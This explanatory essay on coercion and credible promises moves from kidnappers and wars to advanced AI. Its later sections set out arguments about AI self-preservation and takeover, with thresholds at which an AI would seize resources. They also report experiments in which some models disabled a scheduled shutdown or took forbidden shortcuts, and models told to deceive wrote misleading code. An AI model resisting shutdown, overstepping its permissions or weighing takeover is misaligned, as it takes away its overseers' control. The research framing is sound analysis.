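When the two sides meet repeatedly and see the same signal, the responder can set a limit, and both will know when the claimant appears to have exceeded it. If only the responder sees the signal, Wolitzky finds that the claimant still takes everything under a wide range of strategies, although patient players can keep the risk of conflict low. A target that relies on secret intelligence is in this position because it can't show the coercer what it has seen. In a version of the model where fighting never ends once it begins, the probability that the two sides are fighting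 approaches certainty over time.

### The coercer also needs a promise

A coercer may want nothing more from the target and still be afraid to disarm, because the target has less reason to hold back from punishing it for the original threat once the weapon is gone. The target can promise not to retaliate, but the coercer faces the same commitment problem that the target faced when deciding whether to give way.

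Suppose the coercer would lose 80 if punished, and its chance of being punished is 50 percent if it disarms but 10 percent if it secretly keeps one weapon that others suspect it has. Keeping the weapon reduces its expected loss from punishment by 32. If inspectors find the weapon, however, the settlement collapses and the coercer loses 100. If inspections find a hidden weapon 5 percent of the time, the expected loss from being caught is 5, so the coercer keeps the weapon. If they find it 60 percent of the time, the expected loss is 60, and the coercer does better to give it up.

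A target that understands this shouldn't start from a 50 percent chance of a second weapon. If inspections are weak, it should assume that the coercer has probably kept one, and a clean result will barely change its mind. Good inspections make a clean result more informative and give the coercer a reason to disarm. But they also let the target learn when it can safely retaliate. A coercer that fears retaliation may therefore prefer to leave some doubt, even if it has disarmed.

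Schelling describes the same difficulty between a kidnapper and his prisoner. The kidnapper would like to let the prisoner go but fears that he will inform the police. The prisoner would promise to keep quiet, but he will have no reason to keep that promise once he is free. Schelling's solution is for the prisoner to confess to something that would expose him to blackmail or, if he has nothing bad enough to confess, to do such a thing in front of the kidnapper. Each man could then ruin the other by talking, so the kidnapper can believe that the prisoner will stay silent.

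Schelling uses this extreme remedy to show how valuable it can be to be able to bind oneself. He makes the same point about a company's "right" to be sued. Nobody wants to be sued, but a company that no one could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign contracts. A kidnapper's prisoner can't make a binding promise this way, because courts don't enforce promises made under duress.

The confession protects the kidnapper, but it also gives him a new persistent weapon. He could later use the secret to demand money, and the freed prisoner could never be sure that the kidnapper had forgotten it. The prisoner's best protection is that he can still go to the police. The arrangement therefore works best if both men have about as much to lose. If exposure would ruin the prisoner but bring the kidnapper only a short prison sentence, the kidnapper could keep demanding money.

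A country would find it harder to give a coercer this kind of guarantee. One prisoner can decide to stay silent, but a government can't easily bind its successors, courts or allies, any of which might punish the coercer later. Rulers once exchanged hostages to secure such promises.

### Protection or further demands?

A coercer that keeps a weapon only for protection may behave much like one that plans to use it again. Both would hide it and refuse inspections of the places where it might be. Both could truthfully say they feared retaliation. Examining the weapon may do little to tell them apart, since a weapon that can be used to punish an attack can usually also be used to punish a refusal to pay.

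The coercer's willingness to accept limits would be better evidence of its intentions. If it wanted only protection, it might admit to keeping one weapon and let outsiders check that it wasn't building more. It might also agree to store the weapon so that it was slow to use, as long as the weapon could still survive an attack. These limits would matter less to a coercer that wanted only to retaliate than to one that hoped to make new threats. But a refusal would prove little, because even a coercer that wanted only protection might fear that inspectors could help an enemy find the weapon.

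A long period without demands is also evidence that the coercer wants only protection, but it may be weak. Suppose the target thinks the coercer is equally likely to want protection or further concessions. If a coercer that wanted further concessions had a 30 percent chance of making a demand each year, five quiet years would lower the target's estimate that it wants them from 50 percent to about 14 percent. If a patient coercer had only a 5 percent chance each year, the estimate would fall only to about 44 percent.

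The target could also try to remove the coercer's need for protection by offering an amnesty or a third-party guarantee. A coercer that gave up its weapon in return had probably kept it out of fear. One that refused might want to make more demands, or might not trust the offer. Even if it kept the weapon only for protection, it or a successor could later use it for something else.

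## Coercers whose aims have no limit

A coercer that keeps its weapon can make another demand, but it also needs a reason to make one. A kidnapper who wants $50,000 to pay off a debt may leave the family alone once he has it, but one who wants as much money as he can get will demand more whenever he thinks the family will pay.

Aims are satiable if a limited amount of something fully or almost fully meets them. They are open-ended if more would always serve them better and no limited amount comes close to meeting them. The table shows how much three hypothetical coercers value what they hold. The first needs 100 units and has no use for more. The second values each unit slightly less than the one before, with x units worth 100(1 − e^(−x/100)). The third values every unit equally.

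| Units held | Needs 100 | Levels off | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 39 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 63 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 86 | 200 |
| 500 | 100 | 99 | 500 |
| 5,000 | 100 | just under 100 | 5,000 |

The coercer whose gains level off would always accept more, but its aims are satiable because 500 units give it about 99 percent of the value it could ever get.

### When it pays to ask again

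Asking again pays when the chance of success times the gain exceeds the chance of failure times the loss. If s is the chance that the target gives way, G the coercer's gain if it does, and L the coercer's loss if it resists, the condition is

sG > (1 − s)L, or, rearranged, s > L/(G + L).

Suppose each of the three coercers holds 100 units and could demand 30 more. The target would give way with a probability of 0.8, and the coercer would lose 70 if the target resisted, so the expected loss from making the demand is 14. The coercer with no limit expects to gain 24, so it makes the demand. The one that needs only 100 would gain nothing, so it stops. The one whose gains level off values 30 more units at only 9.5, so it expects to gain 7.6 and also stops. This last coercer would make the demand if the probability of success rose to 0.9.

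A coercer with open-ended aims doesn't always make a new demand. If the chance of success fell to 0.6, it would expect to gain 18 and lose 28, and would leave the target alone. It can also stop because it has too much to lose. Suppose it would lose everything it has extracted so far if a demand failed, and each demand for 30 has a 90 percent chance of success. It then stops once it holds more than 270, because its expected loss, a tenth of what it holds, is greater than its expected gain of 27. If its new wealth also made it stronger and raised the chance of success to 95 percent, it would continue until it held 570.

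A target can coexist with a coercer whose aims have no limit only while the coercer's odds of success stay poor, whereas a satiable coercer that has enough will stay away even if the target's defences collapse.

### Enough, but not secure

A coercer whose aims have a limit may still make another demand to protect what it has. Suppose the coercer that needs 100 units holds them, but sees a 20 percent chance that the target will recover its strength and take them all back. Forcing the target to disband half its army would halve that risk, which is worth 10 to the coercer. If the demand has a 0.9 chance of success and the coercer would lose 70 if it failed, the expected gain is 9 and the expected loss is 7, so the coercer makes the demand. Halving the risk again would be worth only 5, which lowers the expected gain to 4.5, so with the same expected loss it makes no further demand.

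A coercer whose demands were almost sure to succeed would go further. At a 0.99 chance of success, it would halve the risk four times before another halving was no longer worthwhile. A coercer with modest aims and overwhelming power may therefore take nearly all of a target's ability to resist, for reasons other than greed. Whatever else Stalin wanted, his demand for Finnish islands to protect Leningrad followed this logic.

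Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, models two parties that bargain over two periods. The strong one may start a war to crush the weak one so that it can avoid making concessions later. A coercer's limited aims give a target little reassurance if the coercer regards the target's survival as a risk.

### How targets judge aims they cannot see

A target can't tell from a first demand for 30 units whether the coercer plans to demand more later. A second demand is better evidence, but a coercer with limited aims may also make one, because the first payment fell short of what it needed or because it wants security. Suppose the target thinks limited and unlimited aims are equally likely, and that a coercer would make a second demand 80 percent of the time if its aims were unlimited and 30 percent of the time if they were limited. A second demand then raises the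 probability of unlimited aims from 50 to 73 percent, which still leaves a fair chance that one more payment would be the last.

A target can also learn about a coercer's limits from what it demands. A group that wants particular prisoners released can run out of prisoners to ask for. Money, land and computing power are useful for almost any purpose, so a demand for them is little evidence of where the coercer will stop.

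People also judge a coercer's aims by its methods. Abrahms (2013) tested this in *The Credibility Paradox* with an experiment on a national sample of American adults. Respondents read about a group that had seized American hostages and promised to lay down its weapons if the authorities freed its imprisoned comrades. In one version the group left the hostages unharmed, and in the other it killed them. Young reports in *Extreme Ideas and Extreme Tactics?* that respondents who read about the killings were 20 percent more likely to give the group's aims the most extreme rating on a seven-point scale. They were also 23 percent more likely to believe that the group would keep its weapons after getting the prisoners back.

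Abrahms regards this as a bias, because the demand was identical in both versions. The experiment shows that people draw the inference but can't establish that it is mistaken. A group that has killed captives has revealed something about how it treats people in its power, so a careful reader might trust its promises less. Young also objects that groups with extreme methods often do have far-reaching aims, as al-Qaeda does, and that Americans surveyed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 may not be typical.

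Cebul and colleagues object on theoretical grounds that if every act that strengthens a threat also weakens the promise, Abrahms's account can't explain why some frightening coercers are easier to believe than others. In their survey, for example, respondents found China easier to believe when it had kept its earlier agreement.

Evidence from real cases is consistent with the experiment. According to Ben Solomon in the *Jerusalem Post*, a later study by Abrahms and Matthew Gottfried found that killing civilians or captives significantly lowered the chance of a bargain, and that governments were readier to deal with hostage-takers who wanted money or prisoners than with those who made political demands. Both findings fit a fear of open-ended aims, but a government may also refuse because rewarding killers is unpopular or because meeting a political demand would mean giving up more. Some experts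 disputed the study's conclusion that terrorism doesn't work, citing Palestinian successes.

### Enemies thought incapable of peace

A target may stop negotiating altogether if it believes that the coercer's character will lead it to break any agreement. Weisiger (2013), in *Logics of War*, calls this a dispositional commitment problem. It differs from the commitment problems that Fearon and Powell describe, in which a promise fails because power is shifting. A settlement with the existing leaders then looks worthless to the target, which will accept no end to the war except replacing them and perhaps remaking their society.

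Weisiger looks for wars in which one side demanded unconditional surrender and held to that demand even when the costs were high and victory was uncertain. Only four conflicts between states since 1816 qualify: the Paraguayan War of the 1860s, the Second World War in Europe, the Second World War in the Pacific, and the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s. Paraguay probably lost more than half its population in its war. Wars that are both long and intense make up only 10 percent of all wars between states but account for 86 percent of battle deaths, and Weisiger blames commitment problems for most of them.

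An enemy that wants everything may still be capable of peace. Weisiger points out that Fearon's case for a deal holds even between two sides with completely opposed interests. To break every agreement, a ruler would have to be indifferent to the losses from war or permanently overconfident. In the rule for asking again, this would mean that L is close to zero or that the ruler keeps overestimating s. A target that hears a coercer declare limitless ambitions should therefore also ask whether anything deters the coercer.

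Weisiger thinks that leaders who conclude that an enemy simply likes war have often misunderstood why it attacked. A declining state attacks because it fears what a rising neighbour will do later. The neighbour had no such plans, so it dismisses the stated reason as an excuse. Before the Paraguayan War, Brazil's leaders seem not to have realised that Paraguay might find their policies threatening. They came to see its ruler, Francisco Solano López, as a tyrant with unlimited ambitions, although he was consistently willing to discuss peace with outside mediators. In the Crimean War, by contrast, Russia basically understood that Britain wanted to keep it from controlling the Black Sea Straits, and it remained open to negotiation.

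A target could reasonably mistake a frightened ruler for one who loves war. Few rulers love war, so an attack alone proves little. An attack with grandiose aims and a justification that the target knows to be false looks like stronger evidence, but frightened rulers attack in this way too. Suppose 2 percent of rulers love war, and the target thinks they are 20 times as likely as other rulers to attack in this way. After such an attack, the target would conclude that there is a 29 percent chance it faces a ruler who loves war. If such rulers are really only three times as likely to attack in this way, the chance is 6 percent.

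Weisiger acknowledges that four cases are too few to test the theory statistically. A mistaken belief about an enemy's aims can lead to the right decision. Franklin Roosevelt believed that Hitler planned to invade the Americas through Brazil, though historians have found no credible evidence of such a plan. But Hitler had already broken his promise that the Sudetenland was his last demand, so the Allies had good reason to distrust his next promise.

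### Why an AI might always want more

The target of a human coercer can at least draw on experience of what people want and when they tend to stop. An advanced AI might have aims that nobody intended, and several writers have tried to work out from general principles whether such aims would have any limit.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom influentially argued that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal (summarised in Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026, *Instrumental Choices*). An AI can't pursue anything once it is switched off, so an AI with almost any aim has a reason to stay running. Money, computing power and influence are also useful for almost any aim.

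The argument shows that resources would usually be worth something to an AI, but not how much. An AI that only had to book a flight would need the price of one ticket and would gain nothing from a second. The argument supports endless demands only if the AI's aims have no limit.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares try to supply that step in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They note that a diver will fight for air if the equipment fails but won't hoard oxygen afterwards. The same diver may still want more wealth or a better world, so the diver's preferences taken together have no limit. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to have many tangled preferences, and a single preference that is never satisfied would give it a use for all remaining resources.

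This correctly describes what the AI would accept if resources were free. Whether it would take a risk to get them depends on the strength and shape of the leftover preference. Imagine an AI that gets a value of 100 from goals it has already met and 0.001 from each further unit of resources. Seizing 1,000 units would add 1. If the AI would lose the 100 by failing, it should try only if its chance of success is above about 99 percent. But seizing 10 million units would add 10,000, so it should then try at any chance above about 1 percent. A weak preference can outweigh all the others if it has no limit and the possible gain is large enough.

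If the leftover preference instead levels off and can never be worth more than 1 in total, the AI still always prefers more, but it needs a 99 percent chance of success however large the prize is. Yudkowsky and Soares treat these two cases alike, because their argument covers any preference that is "not-perfectly-satisfied". They would probably reply that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would run almost no risk. At a 99.9 percent chance of success, even a leftover preference worth 1 would justify the attempt. The dispute would then be more about how powerful the AI is than about its aims.

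They also argue that a satiable AI could be dangerous. An AI that wanted only to paint a car red could spend ever more resources making sure that the car was red and that nobody could repaint it. It might treat humans as a threat because they could build a rival AI. The calculation about halving risks applies here too. Each further gain in certainty is worth less than the one before, so the AI would stop sooner if its next step were riskier.

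Yudkowsky and Soares compare the danger from AI to the way people treat chimpanzees. People destroy chimpanzee habitat mostly without malice, because they want the land and wood and most of them don't care enough about the animals to go without. An AI that wanted little for itself might do the same to people. This wouldn't be coercion, however, because an AI that needs nothing from people has no reason to make demands of them.

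### Aims that are cheap to satisfy

*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers the possibility that some unintended AI aims take very little to satisfy. Its main example is an AI that wants a high score from whatever grades its work. The AI's developers could record the high score without changing the version of the AI that people use. Hunger works similarly in humans. Most people would steal if they had no other way to eat, but very few would once they had eaten.

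Redwood proposes giving an AI nearly everything it wants that is easy to provide, as long as nobody catches it undermining its developers. Suppose the AI would get 99 percent of the value of taking control this way, and it thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the developers will keep their word. Cooperation is then worth about 89 percent of a successful takeover, so the AI should attempt one only if its chance of success is higher than that. If it thinks the chance that the developers will keep their word is only 50 percent, the threshold falls to about 50 percent. The assurance problem is reversed here, because the AI has to believe a human promise.

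The proposal depends on all the AI's unintended aims being modest enough to satisfy with few resources. Redwood considers an AI whose motives are 90 percent modest and 10 percent ambitious. Once the developers have satisfied the modest motives, the ambitious ones largely determine what the AI does next. Redwood adds that such an AI would still fear getting caught more than a purely ambitious one would, because it could lose what the developers give it. That fear might be enough to restrain a weak AI, but Redwood does not expect the proposal to work for an AI vastly more powerful than humanity.

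Developers would also have to find out what the AI wants. When Redwood tried its procedure on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. In one of two trials it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, and in the other it declined both options. An AI might answer this way because it has nothing to hide, or because it expects developers to disapprove of its real aims.

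Instead of discovering satiable aims, developers might try to create them. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs so that each further dollar is worth less to them than the last. It compares two AIs that each see a 50 percent chance of successfully taking over the universe and would be left with nothing if they failed. If one of them values every unit of resources equally, it will cooperate only in return for more than half the universe. The other values w dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01w), which has the same shape as the "levels off" column in the table. If it sees a 51 percent chance that people will pay what they promise, cooperation is better when

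0.51(1 − e^(−0.01w)) > 0.5.

The necessary payment is about $394. If the AI were 90 percent sure of payment, about $81 would be enough. Forethought also considers a much less cautious AI, which would be almost indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 50 percent chance of $2,001. This AI would need about $3.9 million, which might still be cheap for the labour of a superhuman worker.

No promise of payment works if the AI thinks a takeover is more likely to succeed than people are to pay. With a 60 percent chance of success and a 51 percent chance of payment, even a promise of infinite wealth would be worth only 0.51 to it, on a scale where a successful takeover is worth 1, while rebellion would be worth 0.6. Forethought accepts that very powerful AIs may be in this position, and hopes to make deals with earlier ones.

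The $394 also protects people less well against small demands than against a takeover. An AI that already had that sum and could lose it all would need a 98 percent chance of success to gamble on taking over the universe. But if it could threaten somebody for another $100 and would lose only $5 if the person refused, it should make the threat whenever its chance of success exceeds about 8 percent. For an AI that valued every dollar equally, the threshold would be about 5 percent, so risk aversion makes little difference when the AI has little to lose. Forethought notes that too much risk aversion would make things worse, because the AI would rather steal $10 with near certainty than wait for a larger payment that might not come.

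Forethought concedes that developers can't control an AI's preferences precisely, but argues that risk aversion is a broad target and easy to reward accurately in training. Even if that training succeeded, the formula covers only wealth under the AI's control, and the AI may also have preferences about the state of the world. An AI that was cautious about money might still care without limit about something money can't buy.

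### What tests of AI systems have found

Researchers have only recently begun to test whether trained systems have aims of this kind. Most of the evidence is about language models, the systems behind chatbots, when they answer questions or work as agents that use software to complete tasks.

Such models do have consistent preferences when asked to choose. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. A ranking fitted to each model's choices predicted 94 percent of its other choices on average. They then asked the models to write competition entries (essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations) and told them a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. If the preferences worked as motives, the models should have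 written better when the prize was an outcome they ranked highly.

Judges who couldn't see the prizes preferred the entry written for the prize the model had ranked higher 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The judges could detect extra effort, because they preferred entries written after a plain instruction to try hard 76.8 percent of the time. This suggests that a model's stated ranking is poor evidence of what it will work towards. But the models may not have believed that any sponsor existed, and writing a better essay is a very different test from seizing something within reach.

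Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave ten models seven computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team's budget or disabling a scheduled shutdown. Most versions of the tasks forbade the shortcut. Models took it in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut.

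Models took the forbidden shortcut in 37 of 210 runs when the official procedure was blocked, but in only 4 of 210 when it was open. Telling them that success was critical made no difference. In versions that allowed the shortcut, they took it in 17 of 210 runs when it helped with the task and in only one when it didn't. A model that valued credits for their own sake would have had no reason to leave them alone when the task didn't need them. These models seem to have wanted resources as a means to a limited end, and the researchers found no coherent planning against the people the models worked for. However, the tasks were short and ended once the model had finished, so a lasting aim had little opportunity to appear.

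Longer tasks have produced behaviour that looks more like endless accumulation. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models could keep quantities near a target or balance several goals, as an animal balances food and water. The models failed systematically, in ways that resembled a runaway optimiser, a system that pushes one measure ever higher at the expense of everything else. The failures tended to appear after a period of success, so a short test could miss them. A model can also overshoot a target because it has fallen into repeating its own earlier actions, so these failures don't necessarily mean that it has an open-ended aim.

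*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an agent that could choose its own goals but showed little sustained ambition. The agent kept generating the same tasks and failed to recognise what was worth remembering for later. The paper attributes this to training that rewards solving one well-defined problem at a time, and concludes that language models could become strong open-ended agents if developers trained them for it. As a next step, it proposes training agents to choose tasks that build towards distant goals.

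## Ways to make the promise believable

A coercer that intends to stop once the target complies still has to convince the target of this, and a promise alone is not enough. Pauly's remedies, such as attaching a separate penalty to each demand, mainly help coercers that might keep punishing because of a second dispute, an ally or a new discovery. They help less when the coercer could profit from breaking its promise.

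Suppose a coercer would gain 100 by breaking its promise and lose 20 as a result. Its net gain would be 80, so a target that knows these figures should expect it to break the promise. The same loss would deter a coercer that stood to gain only 15. To be believed, the first coercer has to raise the loss above 100, reduce the gain below 20, or make it impossible to break the promise.

### Reputation, third parties and small steps

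The risk of losing a reputation for restraint can help keep a coercer to its promise. In Cebul and colleagues' survey, a record of restraint also made China's promise more believable. If the reputation brings in 5 a year through deals the coercer couldn't otherwise make, and the coercer values each year at 90 percent of the one before, the coercer loses 45 by ruining it. The reputation would have to bring in just over 11 a year to outweigh a gain of 100 from breaking the promise.

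A coercer loses nothing by breaking its promise if it is making its last deal or can return under another name. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving each AI agent a unique identifier so that others can look up how it has behaved. The paper concedes that an agent could also build a reputation for carrying out threats, although it would have to accept whatever it loses by carrying them out.

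A third party can hold a deposit from the coercer and give it to the target if the coercer cheats. In the example, a deposit of just over 80 would bring the loss from cheating above 100. If the third party would detect only 60 percent of betrayals, the coercer would have to deposit about 134. The third party must also be honest, and strong enough to stop the coercer from taking the deposit back. A guarantor that promises to punish cheating must be able and willing to do so, and its willingness may fade after the crisis. Kidnap insurers need less power because they only have to warn one another about kidnappers who cheat.

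Exchanging in small steps reduces the gain from cheating. If the two sides can divide the deal into ten equal parts, the coercer gains only 10 by cheating on one part, so a penalty of 20 is enough to deter cheating. This works for prisoners, money and open country, but not for a mountain pass or a secret, which the target gives up all at once. It also fails if the early steps make the coercer much stronger. And if the only penalty for cheating is losing the rest of the exchange, a known last step undermines every earlier one, as the last round does in Shavell and Spier's model.

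Tying hands means arranging to be worse off later if one breaks a promise. A leader can do this by promising in public, so that voters and allies will object to a betrayal. The most drastic method is to make betrayal impossible, for example by destroying the weapon, but the coercer then has to prove that the weapon is gone.

### Promising not to use overwhelming power

All these devices weaken as the coercer grows stronger. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine an extreme case in which AI gives the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way in every field and keep that position indefinitely. They ask how the United States could promise not to threaten its rivals' survival. They doubt that such an advantage is certain or even possible. But rivals who feared it might attack before the United States could acquire it, so the United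 States would benefit from reassuring them.

The first obstacle is that the coercer may become too powerful for any penalty to deter it. A fine that looks enormous today could be trivial to a country after AI had multiplied its economy. Other states usually punish a promise-breaker by refusing to cooperate with it later, but a dominant state might no longer need their cooperation. American voters might not punish a betrayal that benefited them. Patell and Guest think some deterrent would remain, because a country might prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant, but they don't expect it to be enough.

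The other obstacle is that intentions may change. Elections and appointments bring in new officials, and the same officials may want more once they can get it. Suppose a rival would lose 30 in a preventive war and 150 if it were at the mercy of an aggressive America. If the rival trusts the present government but sees a 10 percent chance that the government will turn aggressive, its expected loss from waiting is 15, so it should wait. At 25 percent, the expected loss rises to 37.5, and it should attack.

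Patell and Guest use a similar calculation to argue that changing intentions can undo a promise backed by a penalty. Their argument holds only if the penalty is too small to restrain an aggressive government. If the government would lose more by breaking the promise than even its most aggressive successor could gain, the rival needn't care who is in office. The two obstacles are closely linked, since a penalty that outweighed every possible gain would remove both.

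### Why money already spent doesn't help

A state might try to prove its good intentions by taking on a large expense immediately. This works for some threats. A government that mobilises troops at great expense shows that it cares about a dispute, because a government that cared less would not have spent the money.

Patell and Guest show that the same method fails for promises of restraint. The table gives the results for an aggressive state that gains 100 by breaking its promise, with a cost of either 20 or 120.

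| When the state bears the cost | Keeps promise (cost 20) | Breaks promise (cost 20) | Keeps promise (cost 120) | Breaks promise (cost 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only if it breaks the promise | 0 | 80 | 0 | −20 |
| Now, with a refund if it keeps the promise | 0 | 80 | 0 | −20 |
| Whatever it does, now or later | −20 | 80 | −120 | −20 |

Before any cost is counted, the state gains 100 by breaking its promise, so a cost of 20 is never enough to stop it. A cost of 120 is enough if the state can avoid or recover it by keeping the promise. If the state bears the cost either way, it still gains 100 by breaking the promise.

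The state's willingness to pay does not reveal its intentions either. If a preventive war would cost America 30, a restrained American government would pay up to 30 to avoid it. An aggressive one would pay up to 130, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to gain 100 later. An aggressive government would therefore pay any sum that a restrained one would. The state that plans to cheat has the most to gain from promising restraint, unlike with threats, where the sincere state has the most to gain.

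The target also usually learns little from a state's willingness to accept a penalty for betrayal. An aggressive state would refuse the penalty only if it preferred an immediate war both to betraying the target later and suffering the penalty, and to holding back from using its advantage. With these numbers, the penalty would have to be at least 130, and the state would have to expect to lose at least 30 by holding back, perhaps because rivals might catch up. Otherwise both kinds of state would accept, so the target should consider whether the penalty is large enough to change what an aggressive state would do.

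### Escrow and partial reassurance

A refundable cost could take the form of escrow, in which an independent party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps its promise. Patell and Guest consider this one of the more promising ideas, though speculative and far outside current policy.

The first difficulty is deciding when to return the deposit, because an aggressive state could wait for the refund and attack the next day. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely. The United States would benefit from the chips every day, and the host could seize or destroy them if it broke its promise, so the arrangement would not need a refund date.

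Economic growth can make the deposit too small. If a country deposits a full year's income and AI then raises its income tenfold, the deposit is worth about five weeks' income. The country could add to the deposit as it grows, or deposit things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. But a deposit large enough to restrain an aggressive state might be politically impossible.

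A state with overwhelming power might also take its deposit back by force. The host could destroy the deposit as soon as it noticed an attack, so the aggressor would have to strike its victim and the host at the same time. This would make betrayal harder, but perhaps not much harder for a state that can already defeat everyone else.

Weaker measures may still help, because rivals will probably be unsure how much danger they face. Suppose a rival sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that America would get one first, and a 60 percent chance that America would use it against others. The overall risk is 15 percent, below the 20 percent at which attacking would be worthwhile in the earlier example. If the first two chances each rose to 70 percent, the overall risk would be 29 percent. America could then prevent an attack by lowering the rival's estimate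 of the chance that it would use the advantage against others from 60 to about 40 percent.

Patell and Guest propose combining several modest steps to make the promise believable. The United States could appoint officials known for restraint, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI systems should behave, and give Congress more control over first strikes and covert action. Some of these steps could backfire by suggesting that new weapons are on the way.

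A government can use such measures because it has voters, a legislature and officials with established careers. If the coercer were an AI, the target would lose most of these sources of reassurance. Further training that changed the AI's aims, or its replacement by a successor, would take the place of elections.

### Removing the option to cheat

Patell and Guest use the term foreclosure guarantee for an action that would make betrayal impossible or nearly so. For example, the United States could build AI systems that lack the abilities needed to dominate other countries, or that have those abilities but refuse to use them even when their operators ask. A rival that was sure of this would not need to guess at American intentions.

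But nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably. Developers would also have to suppress abilities that tend to emerge as systems become more generally capable. Even a harmless research system might invent something that people could turn into a weapon without its help. An AI that helps build its successors would have to pass the restriction on to each of them. Locking in a rule this firmly could stop people from correcting the AI's mistakes, or make a bad rule permanent.

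A rival would also have to verify that the AI systems it knows about lack the dangerous abilities or will refuse to use them, and that no secret systems exist. Methods for checking the first claim are still immature, and thorough inspection could reveal how to build better systems. Even a favourable result might not last, because anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse. To check the second claim, inspectors would have to track large amounts of computing hardware throughout the country, and the owners of that hardware would have many unrelated reasons to object.

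Some guarantees would be easier to check because they cover less. Patell and Guest discuss weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. The owner might fake an attack to make such a weapon fire, while an enemy might hide a real one. A missile that shuts down when it enters another country's airspace only needs to detect its location, which is simpler. Even so, rivals would need to know that the owner had few weapons without the restriction and wasn't building more.

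A state could also set up a mechanism that automatically locks or destroys some of its own assets if it strikes first. Patell and Guest compare this to the process Britain, France and Germany used in 2025 to restore UN sanctions on Iran, in which the sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted otherwise. An automatic penalty doesn't depend on anyone having the courage to impose it after a betrayal, but a false alarm could be disastrous.

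### Promises written in code

People can't show each other their intentions, but a computer program can read another program before choosing its move. Game theorists have studied the effects of this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1.

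In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), the players submit programs that choose for them. If each submits a program that cooperates with an identical program and defects against any other, both get 3. A player who submits a different program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch, even though they play only once and no court enforces the deal.

Cooperating only with exact copies is fragile, because two programs that behave identically but differ by one character would defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that cooperate when they can prove that the other will cooperate. They don't need matching text, and they never cooperate with a program that defects. Programs can also simulate each other, but two programs could go on doing so forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024)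 covers a program that avoids this problem by cooperating without simulating, with a small probability, and otherwise copying what the other does in a simulation. If that probability is 5 percent, a chain of simulations between two such programs lasts about 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, so all the others do too.

A coercer could use the same idea. It could submit a program that punishes the target if the target refuses and permanently leaves it alone if it complies. The coercer would then decide whether to punish a target that has complied before the target makes its own choice. Only the coercer's program would have to be readable, since the coercer can see whether the target has complied.

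A believable promise makes it safer for the target to give way, but the target might not welcome it, because it also makes coercion more profitable. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure against the others' harshest play. If a coercer can inflict a loss of 90 whatever the target does, those outcomes include one in which the target pays 89. Hammond and colleagues point out that ransomware would become more effective if attackers could bind themselves to restore the victim's files. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites earlier work in which the ability to simulate others made new threats possible and left players worse off.

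*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) applies these ideas to advanced AIs that bargain over resources such as computing power. Each AI can bind itself in stages before bargaining starts, for example by ruling out any share below half while leaving the rest of its strategy open. An AI might also refuse to learn what its rival has committed to, so that the rival gains nothing by committing first. If both do this, they may lock in incompatible demands. DiGiovanni assumes that the AIs make only fully credible commitments, and suggests that AIs might make their commitments verifiable by developing interpretability tools, which examine an AI's inner workings.

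### Could people check the code?

Whether people can believe an AI's promise depends on whether they, or tools they trust, can read it. To test whether language models can do this reading, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent of the time after the researchers replaced every meaningful name in the code with a random string.

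More recent models would probably do better, but the task was also easier than checking a coercer's promise. The programs were short, and people had written them for a public library, not to fool an inspector. In a separate experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had models write programs to play against each other. Models told to deceive often tried to exploit their opponents and sometimes wrote code that seemed meant mainly to mislead, but they didn't score much better than their opponents.

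A bigger problem is that the promise has to be in the code that controls the coercer. Today's AI systems run on neural networks, made of billions of numbers that nobody can read as a list of rules. An AI could publish a short, honest-looking program and then ignore it, or obey it while a copy of itself elsewhere did not. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner assumed that every player saw the code that would really run. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this kind of transparency "has yet to find practical applications".

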